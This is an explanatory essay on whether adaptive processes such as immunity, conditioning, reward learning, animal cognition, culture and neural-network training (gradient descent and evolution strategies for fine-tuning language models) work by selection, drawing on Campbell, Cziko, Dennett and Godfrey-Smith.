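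Explanations of antibodies, the proteins with which the body recognises foreign substances, followed the same course. Paul Ehrlich's early theory supposed that the genes already held the information for every antibody the body could make. This became hard to believe once researchers found that the body can recognise substances that are new to it. The *template theory*, which lasted about twenty years, then proposed that the foreign substance, the antigen, shapes the antibody directly, like a mould. In the 1950s the immunologist Niels Jerne pointed out facts that this theory couldn't explain. Cziko's later book *The Things We Do* lists them: antibody production speeds up during a first infection, the body remembers antigens it has met before, and antibodies made late in a response bind better than early ones. If the antigen were a mould, late antibodies should bind no better than early ones.

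The immune system adapts by selection. The body makes an enormous variety of immune cells, each with its own antibody, before it meets the antigen. Cells whose antibodies happen to bind the antigen multiply, so antibody production speeds up. Their antibody genes mutate as they divide, and the best binders multiply most, so the fit improves. Some of their descendants survive for years as memory cells.

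Jerne noticed that the same thing had happened with bacterial resistance. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested the two explanations in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and exposing each to a lethal virus. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none, and a handful had a great many. Resistance had arisen by chance before the bacteria met the virus, and in the cultures with many survivors it had arisen early enough for the resistant bacteria to leave many descendants. Jerne suggested that "perhaps learning is not learning either" and wondered whether the brain would also turn out to work by selection.

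This is a reason to look for selection where a process appears instructive, but not to expect it everywhere. In Cziko's examples, the selective explanation prevailed, and he admits that selective theories of thought and culture remain a minority view. Biology also has exceptions. Many bacteria cut a piece of DNA out of an invading virus, store it in their own genome and use it to recognise the virus next time, and their descendants inherit the piece. The template theory was wrong about human immunity, but it comes close to describing this process.

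Cziko also worries that the universal claim may be true by definition. If "new knowledge" means knowledge that nobody could have foreseen, no experiment could show that somebody foresaw it. He replies that Campbell's bolder statement, about all increases in fit, could be false. We can imagine worlds in which people gain knowledge by prayer. More relevantly, a long tradition in British philosophy held that minds learn by passively associating ideas that occur together, and Campbell and Popper were opposing this kind of view. The claim can therefore be tested, most obviously in an animal that learns by association.

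### Learning by association

Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before they were fed, and came to salivate at the bell alone. Psychologists call this *classical conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another.

Godfrey-Smith describes a simple mechanism that could do this. Suppose nerve cell A responds to food, B responds to the bell, and C makes the dog salivate. A and B both connect to C, but at first only A's connection is strong enough to make C fire. When the bell and the food come together, A makes C fire while B is also active. If B's connection to C is a *Hebbian synapse*, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, it gets stronger when both cells are active together. Eventually B can make C fire without A.

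Suppose C fires when its input reaches 1. Food makes A supply 1, and the bell makes B supply 0.2, so the bell alone doesn't make C fire. If each pairing of bell and food adds 0.2 to B's connection, then after four meals B supplies 1 and the dog salivates at the bell. If a light never comes with food, its connection to C doesn't change.

The dog's brain didn't try out several responses to the bell and keep the best. The pairing of bell and food determined which connection changed and in which direction. Nor did anything depend on reward. Hebb's rule responds only to cells being active together, and it would work in the same way if A responded to an electric shock and C made the dog flinch. This is why Godfrey-Smith calls classical conditioning instructive. He calls animals capable of it *Humean creatures*, after David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that ideas occurring together come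 to prompt one another, by a kind of attraction that had nothing to do with reward. (A language model that learns which words follow which looks like a relative.)

A defender of the strong claim could object that the connections from the bell, the light and a hundred other signals already existed and that experience selected one of them, but this stretches the word "selected". When an animal learns by reward, the effect of an action determines whether the animal repeats it. In the Hebbian case, the bell's connection begins to strengthen before it has had any effect. Each connection comes to reflect how often its signal accompanied food, and would do so even if it were the only one.

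The example also shows where Dennett's argument goes wrong. He treats input as arbitrary, so that the learner has to protect itself by rejecting most of it. The dog can't predict when the bell will ring, but the ring does predict food, because somebody rings the bell before meals. The input therefore already carries the information the dog needs. Dennett could say that a synapse "rejects" signals that don't coincide with food. But then almost any orderly response to input would count as selection, and the strong claim would avoid counterexamples only because it no longer ruled anything out.

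Conditioning in real animals is often more sophisticated than anything three cells could do. In one experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime, and some of them then drank lime without sugar. Those rats later preferred orange more strongly than rats whose second drink was sweetened lime, as if they had worked out that the orange must have been the source of the sugar. A brain that did this by weighing rival explanations would be using something like selection. But the strong claim covers every adaptive process, so one simple mechanism that adapts an animal without selection is enough to refute it.

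The neuroscientist Björn Brembs thinks most laboratory tasks can be described as either reward learning or conditioning. An animal that repeats a rewarded action could just be learning that the experience of pressing a lever predicts food, which would make reward learning a form of conditioning. Godfrey-Smith argues that the prediction alone gives the animal no reason to press. A purely Humean animal would have to wait until the lever happened to go down and then get ready to eat. For the same reason, conditioning can attach an old response to a new signal but can't supply a new response.

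### What remains of the weak claim

The old response had to come from somewhere. Dogs salivate at food because natural selection favoured ancestors that did, and it presumably favoured synapses that change in useful ways too. An animal completely blind to reward could still benefit from conditioning, but only because selection had already given it suitable responses to food and danger. The weak claim therefore survives, and both Cziko and Godfrey-Smith accept something like it. Cziko concludes that Campbell went too far if he meant that every mechanism producing fit must be selective in its present operation, but that any instructive mechanism able to produce new adaptation must owe its own origin to selection. (He puts backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network, among the instructive mechanisms.)

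The weak claim is plausible for mechanisms that reliably produce *useful* fit, but not for every case in which one thing takes on the shape of another. A footprint fits the foot that made it without any selection. Cziko's own example is a new engine whose parts wear into a better fit. Engineers designed the engine, but the last improvement comes only from metal rubbing on metal.

Natural selection can explain why dogs learn what comes before food, but not why one dog salivates at a bell and the dog next door at the sound of a tin opener. That difference comes from what the two dogs have heard. Dennett's question about the robot's play applies here too, because the dogs inherited the means of learning from their ancestors but learned which sound precedes food from experience. Showing that selection lies behind an ability therefore leaves open how much of the ability selection explains.

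### What does reward learning copy?

The strong claim fails for conditioning, but reward learning still looks like a clear case of selection. How closely it resembles Darwinian selection is a separate question. *A general account of selection* (2001), by the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn, sets out stricter criteria than Campbell's. Selection must involve repeated rounds of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, with the interaction affecting what gets replicated. The paper applies these criteria to three cases.

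| | What replicates | Source of variation | What interacts with the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Mutation and reshuffling | Mostly whole organisms |
| Immune response | Immune cells and their antibody genes | Random joining of gene segments, then mutation as the cells divide | Antibodies, with antigens inside the body |
| Learning by reward | Unclear | Differences between one performance and the next | Actions, mostly with things outside the body |

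Immune cells easily meet the criteria, because they divide, their genes vary, and the antigen affects which of them divide most. The bottom row is harder to fit. Dennett writes that unrewarded pairings of stimulus and response die out "by failing to reproduce", but it is hard to say what reproduces when a pairing is rewarded. A lever press is over in a second and doesn't produce the next one. The nervous system produces both, through connections that last and grow stronger or weaker but don't copy themselves. Successive presses therefore come from the same changing connections rather than from one another.

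Reward can nevertheless change behaviour in the same proportions as selection changes a population. The economist John Cross described a simple rule in which an action that earns a reward *r*, between 0 and 1, becomes more likely by the fraction *r* of the distance to certainty, while the alternatives shrink in proportion. Suppose an animal presses the left and right levers equally often, and the left always pays 0.4 and the right 0.2. After a left press, the probability of pressing left rises from 0.5 to 0.7. After a right press, it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The average change is a rise of 0.05. In general, for an action with probability *p*,

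average change in *p* = *p* × (*r* − average reward).

If *p* is a type's share of a population and *r* is its rate of reproduction, this is the standard equation for natural selection among types that breed true. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that learning by Cross's rule closely follows that equation when the steps are small.

So an animal can adapt as though its actions were breeding, although nothing is copied. Reward learning fits Campbell's scheme, which requires only that successful variants be preserved and produced again. It fits the account of Hull and his colleagues only if "replication" includes repetition by a lasting mechanism. An action that makes no copies can't spread as some stretches of DNA do, by being copied within the genome even when this doesn't benefit the organism. It recurs because it was reinforced, so if it is harmful, the fault usually lies in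 the reinforcers or in a change of circumstances.

### Are human ideas blind?

The universal claim has met most resistance over human thought, which was Campbell's original subject. In *Creativity as cognitive selection*, Simonton (2001) responded to Hull and his colleagues by asking how creative thought could fit their system, since people produce ideas by more than one mental process.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that scientists design their ideas to solve problems they have recognised, whereas a mutation doesn't arise because it would help. New hypotheses should therefore be correct more often than chance. In *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, Cziko answers that people with a purpose still can't foresee which ideas will achieve it. A physicist may search constantly for a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, and still not know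 which sample will work. Any improvement in her guesses comes from knowledge that she or someone else gained earlier.

Both of them can be right about the physicist. Her training lets her rule out nearly every possible substance, but she may be guessing among the fifty that remain. They disagree about whether her knowledge or her guessing deserves the credit. If background knowledge cut a million candidates to fifty, it seems odd to attribute the discovery to blind search, even though blind search made the final selection. Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament was closer to blind trial. He tried dozens of materials, including hair from a man's beard, before carbonised sewing thread worked in 1879.

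Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames the long stalemate on both sides' failure to define creativity and blindness. Using the same three quantities as in his formula for sightedness (initial probability *p*, usefulness *u* and prior knowledge of that usefulness *v*), he defines an idea's creativity as

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

The improbable but useful idea from the earlier example has a sightedness of 0.045 and a creativity score of 0.405. A routine solution (0.9 for all three) has a sightedness of 0.729 and a creativity score of 0.009. Simonton concludes that creativity is inversely related to sightedness. But much of this follows from the formulas, because knowing an idea's value in advance raises sightedness and lowers creativity by definition, so Cziko's worry about tautology applies here too.

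Someone who doesn't know whether a strange new idea is any good has to test it to find out. That is a good argument that creative people need to select among their ideas, but it doesn't show how they come up with them. In his slides *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), Simonton presents the theory as both a philosophical proposition and a psychological hypothesis and says that the two support each other. However, the philosophical proposition could be nearly true by definition even if the psychological hypothesis were false of most human thinking.

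The psychologist Liane Gabora has a different objection, which would hold even if thinkers had no foresight. Selection needs several distinct variants to choose from, and she thinks a person working on a problem often has only one idea, which is vague at first and changes as they consider it from different sides. When a cook thinks "something sour", then "lemon", then "preserved lemon", each thought makes the previous one more definite, so the cook is refining one idea rather than choosing among three. Gabora adds that biological adaptation needs selection because organisms mostly don't pass on what they acquire during life, whereas a thinker can keep every improvement to a half-formed idea.

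Campbell's defenders can say that the cook was never aware of the rejected candidates. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described a sleepless night when ideas seemed to collide until some locked together, and he supposed he had glimpsed a sorting process that is normally unconscious. Dennett likes the idea but suspects that Poincaré partly reconstructed the experience afterwards. Appealing to unconscious candidates is also a little too convenient unless some experiment can detect them.

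Sketches and drafts are better evidence than memory, because people tend to forget their failures. Picasso boasted, "I do not seek, I find". Dennett didn't believe him, because he had seen an exhibition in Valencia of dozens of Picasso's variations on a single theme. The drawings suggest that Picasso was searching, but if each one grew out of the one before, they fit Gabora's account at least as well as Campbell's.

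## Do the layers form a tower in the animal world?

Dennett meant the floors of his tower to be real steps in the evolution of minds as well as a way of sorting them. If they are real steps, each capacity should appear only in lineages that already have the one below it. An animal that planned but couldn't learn from reward would be a counterexample.

The layers can form a tower even though species form a branching tree. For example, insects and mammals might have acquired reward learning separately, but the order would still hold if the ancestors of both already had the capacity below it. Godfrey-Smith adds that such an order can hold as a matter of principle or merely because of how evolution happened to go. The lowest step holds as a matter of principle, because reward learning needs inborn reinforcers. Whether the order holds at the higher steps depends on evidence about living animals.

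### The lower floors

Godfrey-Smith inserts Humean creatures, which learn what predicts what, between Dennett's Darwinian and Skinnerian ones. His evidence comes mainly from a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. By then researchers had found classical conditioning in most of the major groups of animals with a left and a right side, apart from a few exceptions such as millipedes, barnacles and sea squirts. Reward learning was much patchier. Bees, crabs and crickets could do it, but nobody had reported it in spiders, wasps or any worm, although spiders, wasps and some worms can learn by classical conditioning. So every group known to learn from reward could also learn by classical conditioning, but not the other way round.

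A gap in the review doesn't prove that an animal lacks an ability. The experimenters may have used the wrong stimulus, or found nothing and never published. But if the pattern is roughly right, reward learning probably evolved several times, each time in animals that could already learn by conditioning.

Godfrey-Smith didn't know whether anyone had tested box jellyfish, which have no left and right side but behave in unusually complex ways. In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that these jellyfish can learn. In a tank with faint grey stripes that looked like distant mangrove roots, the jellyfish often bumped into the wall at first, but within minutes they were turning away in time. The researchers classified this as learning from the consequences of behaviour. But the jellyfish already turned away from obstacles they could see clearly, so they may only have learned that a faint stripe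 predicts a bump, which would make them Humean.

Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't learn from reward without being able to learn by conditioning. Conditioning probably came first because it needs only a few suitable synapses, whereas reward learning also needs some way for the results of an action to change what the animal does next time. This order doesn't fit well with Dennett's picture, in which one selective process is built on another, because the first kind of learning that natural selection produced was instructive and a second selective process came only later.

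### Above reward learning

Godfrey-Smith finds no such order above reward learning. Different lineages seem to have acquired different combinations of abilities:

- **Abstraction.** Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to a new pair, even when the smaller shape looks more like the one that used to earn the reward.
- **Mapping.** Honeybees can find their way home after experimenters have disrupted the cues that simpler methods of navigation need. Octopuses return from long, looping trips, often from a new direction, though nobody knows how.
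- **Imitation.** Bees, stingrays and tortoises can all copy others in some form.
- **Causal reasoning.** Suppose wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. A Humean creature can learn to expect fruit when it is windy, and a Skinnerian one that happens to shake a branch can learn to do it again. An animal that reasons about causes can see that it could shake the branch itself.

Bees may have the first three without the fourth. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate, but whether they can map or abstract is unknown.

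The branches can also rejoin. Planning in the strong sense, in which an animal works out the consequences of its options before acting, might build on causal reasoning, on a map or on both, so rats and crows could have reached it by different routes. Godfrey-Smith allows that a single innovation may underlie several of these abilities, in which case the layers would partly form a tower.

### Crows, children and a falling block

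New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild. If skill with tools led to causal reasoning, these crows should be good at using what they have seen to produce a new action. *Of babies and birds* (Taylor, Cheke and colleagues, 2014) tested this with eight wild-caught crows and 22 two-year-old children.

The apparatus was a clear plastic box with a piece of meat on a platform inside. A block falling on the platform turned it and dropped the meat through an opening. Five of the crows had two kinds of trial in mixed order. In one, the block sat on a ledge above the platform with more meat wired to it. When a crow pulled at this meat, it knocked the block down and saw the other piece come out. In the other, the block lay on the ground outside the box with no meat attached, and the crow had to pick it up and drop it through the right one of six holes. The children had the same task, with a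 marble as the reward.

None of the five crows succeeded in 100 attempts each. All of them touched the block early on, but by the end they ignored it when it lay on the ground. Sixteen of the children succeeded, one of them before seeing the block work. The other 15 needed about six trials on average, counting both kinds.

The remaining three crows learned the same action in an average of about 112 trials, through small, rewarded steps that began with pushing the block off the ledge and ended with lifting it from the ground. So the first five probably failed because they hadn't worked out what to do, not because they couldn't lift the block. They had learned the action that was rewarded, which was pushing the block when it was on the ledge.

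The children's success is less clear-cut than it appears from the totals. The team analysed 14 of the successful children in detail, and five of them first put the block into a wrong hole, so they may have used trial and error. The other nine used only the right hole, far more than expected by chance. An adult also encouraged the children to "get the ball" but didn't tell them how.

A published reply, *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, objects to the methods of *Of babies and birds* and to its reading of earlier work. In an earlier experiment, crows that had pushed a platform with their beaks to get food later dropped stones on it when it was out of reach. Taylor and colleagues answer that those birds had felt the contact, whereas the crows in *Of babies and birds* could only watch one object hit another. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, describes a follow-up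 in which crows could choose between heavy objects and objects too light to move the platform. They showed no preference, which suggests that they were trying to touch the platform and did not understand that force mattered.

Yet the same species seems able to plan. In research that *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* reviews, New Caledonian crows used one tool to get another, and the second tool to get food, even though they couldn't see all the parts of the task at once. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four crows chose different objects depending on which apparatus they had seen the experimenters set up for later. (Five other crows never passed the initial training.) So planning may not require the ability to turn an observed effect into a new action. But Taylor warns against reading too much into any one failure, since New Caledonian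 crows had also failed to show mental simulation in string tests before they succeeded with tools.

### Copying without planning

Animals with no known talent for planning can learn from one another, although Dennett's tower puts culture above planning. Red-footed tortoises mostly live alone, but in a 2010 experiment by Anna Wilkinson and colleagues, tortoises that had watched a trained one get round a fence to reach food managed to do the same. Tortoises without a demonstrator failed. In 2013 Kerstin Thonhauser and colleagues found that stingrays learned to get food out of a tube in fewer trials after watching others. The last common ancestor of stingrays and mammals lived at least 450 million years ago, so imitation almost certainly evolved more than once.

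Social learning may not need a mechanism of its own. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that much of it is ordinary associative learning in which another animal supplies the stimulus. A tortoise that sees another tortoise reach food by a certain route may simply find that route more attractive.

None of this makes a tortoise Gregorian, because a way round a fence isn't a tool for thinking. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that social learning is common in animals as different as rats, pigeons and octopuses, but that these animals could learn most of the same behaviour alone. Culture that accumulates over generations is rare, though New Caledonian crows may have a little. Some cut tapering tools from pandanus leaves in several steps, and *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that captive adults who had never made one didn't do so when given the leaves. Young crows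 that make these tools have at least one parent that uses them, though this could have explanations other than learning from parents. Dennett could therefore keep thinking tools, but not social learning, at the top of his tower.

### Rogers's model

Imitation need not make a population better off, even though an imitator benefits from another animal's trial and error without doing the trials itself. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*. *Model 18*, part of an online series on modelling cultural evolution, rebuilds the argument with convenient numbers.

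Every animal has a basic fitness of 1 and gains another 1 if its behaviour suits the environment. Learning by trial and error costs 0.2 and finds the right behaviour half the time, so an animal that learns this way has an average fitness of

1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

An imitator pays nothing and copies a random member of the previous generation. In one generation in ten, however, the environment changes and everything the previous generation did becomes wrong. The first imitator is surrounded by trial-and-error learners, half of whom got it right, so its average fitness is

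1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45.

Imitators do better, so they spread. But they never check the environment themselves, and as they become more common they increasingly copy one another's outdated behaviour. Once five-sixths of the population are imitators, only a third of all animals behave correctly on average. An imitator's fitness is then

1 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 1.3.

Neither type now has an advantage, so the mixture is stable. The population's average fitness rose while imitators were rare, but it is now back where it started. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because trial-and-error learners do equally well however many imitators there are. When the two types are equally fit, everyone must therefore be at the trial-and-error learners' level.

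Culture can pay if animals no longer have to be one type or the other. *Model 18* adds "critical learners", a strategy that Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed in 2007. A critical learner copies first and turns to trial and error only if the copied behaviour fails. In a population made up entirely of such animals, copying succeeds about 82% of the time and the rest try for themselves. Their average fitness is about

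1 + 0.82 + 0.18 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.87.

This requires an animal that can learn in both ways and can tell when a copied behaviour isn't working. Copying supplies the candidate behaviour, and the animal's own experience tests it. Rogers lists other changes that might make culture beneficial, such as copying successful individuals more often than unsuccessful ones. These changes also add some form of selection to blind copying.

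### Dennett's caricatures

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck asked how small changes to existing abilities could have carried animals from one of Dennett's floors to the next. In his reply, *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett admits that he "skimped" on this question. He says all four creatures are deliberate caricatures, more like specifications for kinds of minds than descriptions of real animals.

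Dennett also describes an intermediate between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. When such an animal is about to act, each option immediately arouses a good or bad feeling, a kind of "smell", and the animal ranks its options by these feelings. The Garcia effect is an extreme case, in which a single illness after eating a food is enough to make it repellent. Dennett considers this a crude substitute for a model of the world, because experimenters can easily fool a rat that relies on it. People use such substitutes too, as when a scientist dislikes the sound of a hypothesis and never considers whether it might be true.

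This brings Dennett closer to Godfrey-Smith's strong reading of "Popperian". In *Kinds of Minds*, a gut reaction to a contemplated action was one way of being Popperian, but here it is a step towards being Popperian. Allowing intermediate cases also answers the objection that the floors are too sharply divided, but not the objection about branching, because a gradual progression from reward learning to planning to culture is still a single order.

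### Culture as a source of thinking

Heyes's book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) reverses part of the tower's order. It argues that culture produces several distinctively human ways of thinking, including imitation, language and understanding other minds. On this account, children inherit powerful general learning abilities and a tendency to attend to faces and voices, but acquire the more specialised mechanisms from the people around them.

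Reading is the clearest precedent. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a specific capacity for reading, yet learning to read makes a region of the brain respond especially to written words. Heyes thinks that imitation develops in a similar way. A baby can see an adult raise their eyebrows but can't see its own, so it has to learn how the movement it feels matches the one it sees. It can learn this when adults copy its expressions or when it looks in a mirror.

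If this is right, newborn babies shouldn't be able to imitate facial expressions. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first weeks and found no good evidence of imitation. Andrew Meltzoff disputes that conclusion. Heyes's claim about language is more controversial still, since many linguists think children are born with abilities specific to it. But reading is enough to show that culture can add new mechanisms for thinking as well as new ideas.

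### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also change what later generations inherit, even if nothing an animal learns enters its genes. Suppose a drought leaves a population of birds with little to eat except hard nuts, which each bird must learn to open. Those born with stronger beaks or more interest in nuts learn sooner and leave more offspring. After many generations, young birds may open nuts with hardly any practice. This is called the *Baldwin effect*, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

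Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each of 1,000 organisms had 20 switches, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings was useful. Genes fixed some switches correctly and others wrongly, and left the rest adjustable. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct switches was no fitter than one with none, so selection could not favor organisms that were closer to the right combination. With learning, each organism could try up to 1,000 random settings of its adjustable switches, and the sooner it found the right combination, the more offspring it had. An organism with ten correct switches and ten adjustable ones had a 62% chance of finding it. Organisms born with more correct switches tended to find it faster, so genes for correct settings spread and genes for wrong ones died out. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) notes that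 learning gave value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise have been useless.

*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* notes that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms searched at random, which isn't quite learning. Their environment also never changed. If the birds' food supply kept shifting between nuts and insects, an inborn routine for opening nuts would be less useful than the ability to learn. Learning can even slow genetic change by making inborn differences matter less. A bird born knowing how to open a nut gains little if every other bird can learn it in a minute. For the same reason, many of the switches in the simulation stayed adjustable.

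## Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms tried switch settings at random until one worked. Developers rarely train neural networks this way. Their usual method, *gradient descent*, adjusts all the weights a little at each step, and it calculates the direction of each adjustment instead of finding it by trial. But mathematicians have shown that random mutation and selection can move a network along the same average path. Whether this makes gradient descent a kind of selection depends on what else the two processes share.

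### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network is doing, the *loss*. Gradient descent changes each weight *w* by

change in *w* = −*α* × ∂*L*/∂*w*.

Here *α* is the learning rate, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss *L*, or how fast the loss rises as this weight increases while the others stay the same. If the slope is positive, the weight goes down.

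One could measure each slope by nudging one weight and running the network again, but a model with seven billion weights would need seven billion extra runs per step. *Backpropagation* gets all the slopes from one run forwards and one calculation backwards. For example, a tiny network multiplies its input by a first weight and the result by a second. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6. If the correct output is 5, the loss, defined as half the squared error, is 0.5.

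Backpropagation starts at the output, where the slope of the loss equals the error, 1. The second weight multiplies the number 2, so its slope is 1 × 2 = 2. The first weight's effect on the output is multiplied by the second weight, 3, so its slope is 1 × 3 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 1.85 and 2.9, and the output falls to 5.365. In a large network, backpropagation works backward one layer at a time, using each layer's slopes to calculate those of the layer before.

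This procedure never tried out a different pair of weights. The error and the numbers already inside the network determined which way and how far each weight should move. This is why Cziko counted backpropagation among the instructive mechanisms.

### Mutating a single network

Mutation and selection get far less information from each trial. Suppose a random mutation raises the first weight to 2.1 and lowers the second to 2.8. The output becomes 5.88 and the loss falls to 0.39, so selection keeps the mutation. But the first weight moved in the wrong direction, and the mutation survived only because the change to the second weight more than made up for it. The test gives one number for the whole variant, so it can't show which change reduced the loss.

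Over many small mutations these mistakes average out. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a scheme that adds an independent random number, with standard deviation *σ*, to every weight. The scheme keeps any mutation that lowers the loss, and keeps one that raises it by Δ*L* with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*L*), so a larger *β* makes the test stricter. As the mutations get smaller, the average movement of the weights approaches gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2.

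The reason is that every mutation is as likely as its exact opposite. The scheme always accepts whichever of the two lowers the loss, and it rejects the other slightly more often when the slope is steeper. On average, the network therefore moves down the slope. If the scheme instead rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network still moves downhill on average, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

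The result is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, although simulations with larger ones came close to it. It concerns a single network, so it shows that selection can approximate gradient descent without a population, but it doesn't cover schemes in which several networks exchange weights or in which mutations change a network's structure. It also describes the average of many runs, and each run also moves randomly in every direction.

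The equivalence therefore shows that trial and error can produce the same average result as following a calculated slope, but not that calculating a slope is a form of trial and error. A walker who can see the slope and another in fog who tries random steps and undoes most of the uphill ones could take the same average path down a hill, but only the second is using generate-and-test.

### Evolution strategies

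*Evolution strategies* try many variants and then combine them. The original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. Modern versions make *N* copies of the parent, add a random number *σε* to each weight of each copy, and score the copies. They then change each weight of the parent by

change in *w* = *α* × average of (score × *ε*) / *σ*.

If copies with a higher value of some weight tend to score better, that weight goes up.

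The two-weight network shows how this recovers the slopes. Raising both weights by a tiny amount *s* raises the loss by about 5*s*. Raising the first and lowering the second raises it by about *s*. Dividing each change in loss by *s* and multiplying it by the direction in which each weight moved, +1 or −1, gives 5 and 5 for the first trial and 1 and −1 for the second. The averages are 3 and 2, the slopes that backpropagation found. The second trial alone would have given the second weight's slope the wrong sign, because the first weight had the larger effect on the loss.

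The general derivation works the same way. For small changes, a copy's gain in score is the sum, over all weights, of slope times change. Multiplying this sum by the change in one weight and averaging over many copies leaves that weight's slope, because the other weights' random numbers are independent of this one and their contributions average to zero. Strictly, the method estimates the slope of the *average* score in a region around the parent. It therefore works even for a score such as the number of correct answers, which goes up in jumps and has no useful slope of its own. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), the estimate converges on the parent's own slope in very large networks if *σ* shrinks faster than 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of weights. The condition is needed because the total length of a random change is about *σ*√*d*.

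With a finite number of copies, the other weights' contributions don't cancel completely, and the more weights there are, the more noise they add. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the exact size of the error where the score changes in a straight line. If *G*² is the sum of the squared slopes and the method tries *N* random directions, each forwards and backwards, then

average squared error = *G*² × (*d* + 1) / *N*.

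With one direction, the estimate for each of the *d* weights has a variance of about *G*², the squared length of the gradient, because all the weights contribute noise to it. With seven billion weights and 30 directions, the typical error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the gradient's length would take about seven billion directions.

### Thirty copies of a large model

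Evolution strategies can fine-tune large language models, although this calculation suggests they should be useless for it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every weight in models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights with only 30 copies of the model per step. Earlier experiments had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. The task, Countdown, was to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 to make 950. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 10% to 60.5% accuracy, while PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of fine-tuning by reward, reached 20.1% and 32.5%. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO.

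Later comparisons found a much smaller difference. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found evolution strategies within three or four points of GRPO, and suggested that the studies may have set up GRPO differently.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that evolution strategies scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on four tasks, but that the two methods changed the model in very different ways. When they trained a model on the four tasks in turn, evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did. Most of this was random movement that had little to do with the tasks. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO.

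The number of copies needed varies widely. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) got improvements with just two copies by not rescaling the scores within each group. With two copies, the usual rescaling turns any difference, however small, into +1 and −1. Training from scratch seems to need far more copies. Sarkar and colleagues used up to 1,048,576 per step to train a small language model, which predicted text slightly better than one trained by backpropagation. But this took about 180 times as much computing time, and the two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method.

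### Progress when every copy is worse

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most revealing result on the question of selection. Partway through training, the parent kept improving even though nearly all its altered copies, and often all 30, scored worse than it did. This happened with two language models of about seven billion weights, on Sudoku and Countdown, and with a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

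Random changes to billions of weights nearly always have the same total length, and at that distance a well-trained model loses accuracy in almost every direction. But the losses differ slightly. If most copies lose six points and one loses only four, that copy probably moved in a better direction. The method compares the copies, so the loss they share cancels. It then moves the parent a much shorter distance, towards the changes that did less harm and away from those that did more.

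Averaging over *N* copies leaves the useful part of the movement at full size and divides the random part by √*N*. With 30 copies, the random part is still about 15,000 times larger than the useful part. But large language models tolerate random changes to their weights surprisingly well, so an estimate that is almost entirely noise can still improve the model.

Dailey and colleagues also tested two methods closer to ordinary selection. Smaller alterations produced some copies that beat the parent, but training progressed less because tiny irregularities in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions. Moving the parent a short way towards the best of the 30 copies worked, but not as well as the weighted average.

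A process that kept the best of the parent and its 30 copies would have stopped as soon as all the copies were worse than the parent. Modern evolution strategies generate and test candidates but keep none of them. The next parent is a new, untested set of weights. If a selective process is one that keeps some of the variants it has already produced, these strategies don't quite qualify.

### The replicator equation

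In reward learning, actions vary instead of weights. Under Cross's rule, described earlier, an action's probability *p* changes on average like a variant's share of a population, according to the *replicator equation*:

rate of change of *p* = *p* × (*r* − average *r*),

where *r* is the action's reward or the variant's rate of reproduction. A variant with twice the average advantage grows twice as fast, and so does one with twice the share, because more of its members are reproducing.

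Börgers and Sarin's result doesn't guarantee that every learner ends up like a large population, even when the learning steps are small. An animal that happens to press the worse of two levers many times in a row can become almost certain to press it again. Rare variants can similarly disappear from small populations by chance.

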